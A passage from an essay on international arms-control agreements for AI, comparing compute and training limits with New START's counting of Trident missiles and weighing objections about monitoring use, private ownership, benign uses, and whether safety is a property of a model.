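A Trident had either nuclear or conventional warheads when it left port, but a general-purpose model has no fixed role, and a user can switch from a medical question to a cyberattack in a minute. Scher and colleagues argue that governments should control training, because it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than what people are doing with an old one. They add that this works only if governments act before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run.

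That condition looked more plausible when they wrote in 2025, before the release of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. An agreement that covers only training comes too late for models at this level. Monitoring their use is harder than monitoring training. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale use out of their study, although they concede that a frontier model may be dangerous without running at large scale.

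#### The benign uses are worth far more

Counting a few dozen conventional Tridents toward New START's limits would have been a small burden. Most people who use AI models have no connection with weapons, so a rule that treated every use as dangerous would be a far greater one.

This objection is strong against a ban but much weaker against counting. Counting a conventional warhead was a burden because it took the place of a nuclear one under a ceiling. If there is no ceiling, as under the EU's rule, the developer of a counted model has to pay only for testing and reporting.

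#### Private companies own the systems

The American and Soviet governments owned the missiles they agreed to limit, but private companies own most leading AI models and data centers, and they might challenge an agreement in court or move their work abroad. Still, governments already inspect private industry for safety and arms control. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and that Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

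Those precedents are a better reply to the legal objection than to the commercial one. A foreign inspector at a chemical plant may learn some trade secrets, but an inspector at an AI company might be able to copy its main product.

#### Safety is not a property of a model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more basic objection in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argued that whether an output is harmful usually depends on context the model does not have. A model writing a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, because the dangerous part of a phishing email may be a link the sender adds afterward. They compared trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can misuse. They would put most defenses elsewhere, such as in the filters that email providers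 use against phishing.

If they are right, the exemption for a safe version is based on a mistake, because inspectors would be looking inside the model for safety, which depends on the model's surroundings. The hospital model in the example would be neither safe nor dangerous until someone used it.

Supporters of limits can accept much of this and still want a threshold. A limit on compute or capability requires only that some abilities be dangerous enough in the wrong hands to justify controlling who has them, and nobody has to call a model safe. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capabilities directly, but use compute because it can be measured before training. They also doubt that defenses can always keep up, and give biological weapons as a possible case where attack is cheap and defense is very hard.

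Each side seems right about different abilities. Almost everyone who asks for a persuasive email has an innocent reason, and good filters catch many of those who don't. Very few people need help making a pathogen more dangerous, and no filter protects the victims once someone has released it. Cybersecurity is the hardest case for both sides, because defenders need the same skill as attackers and often need it before attackers do.
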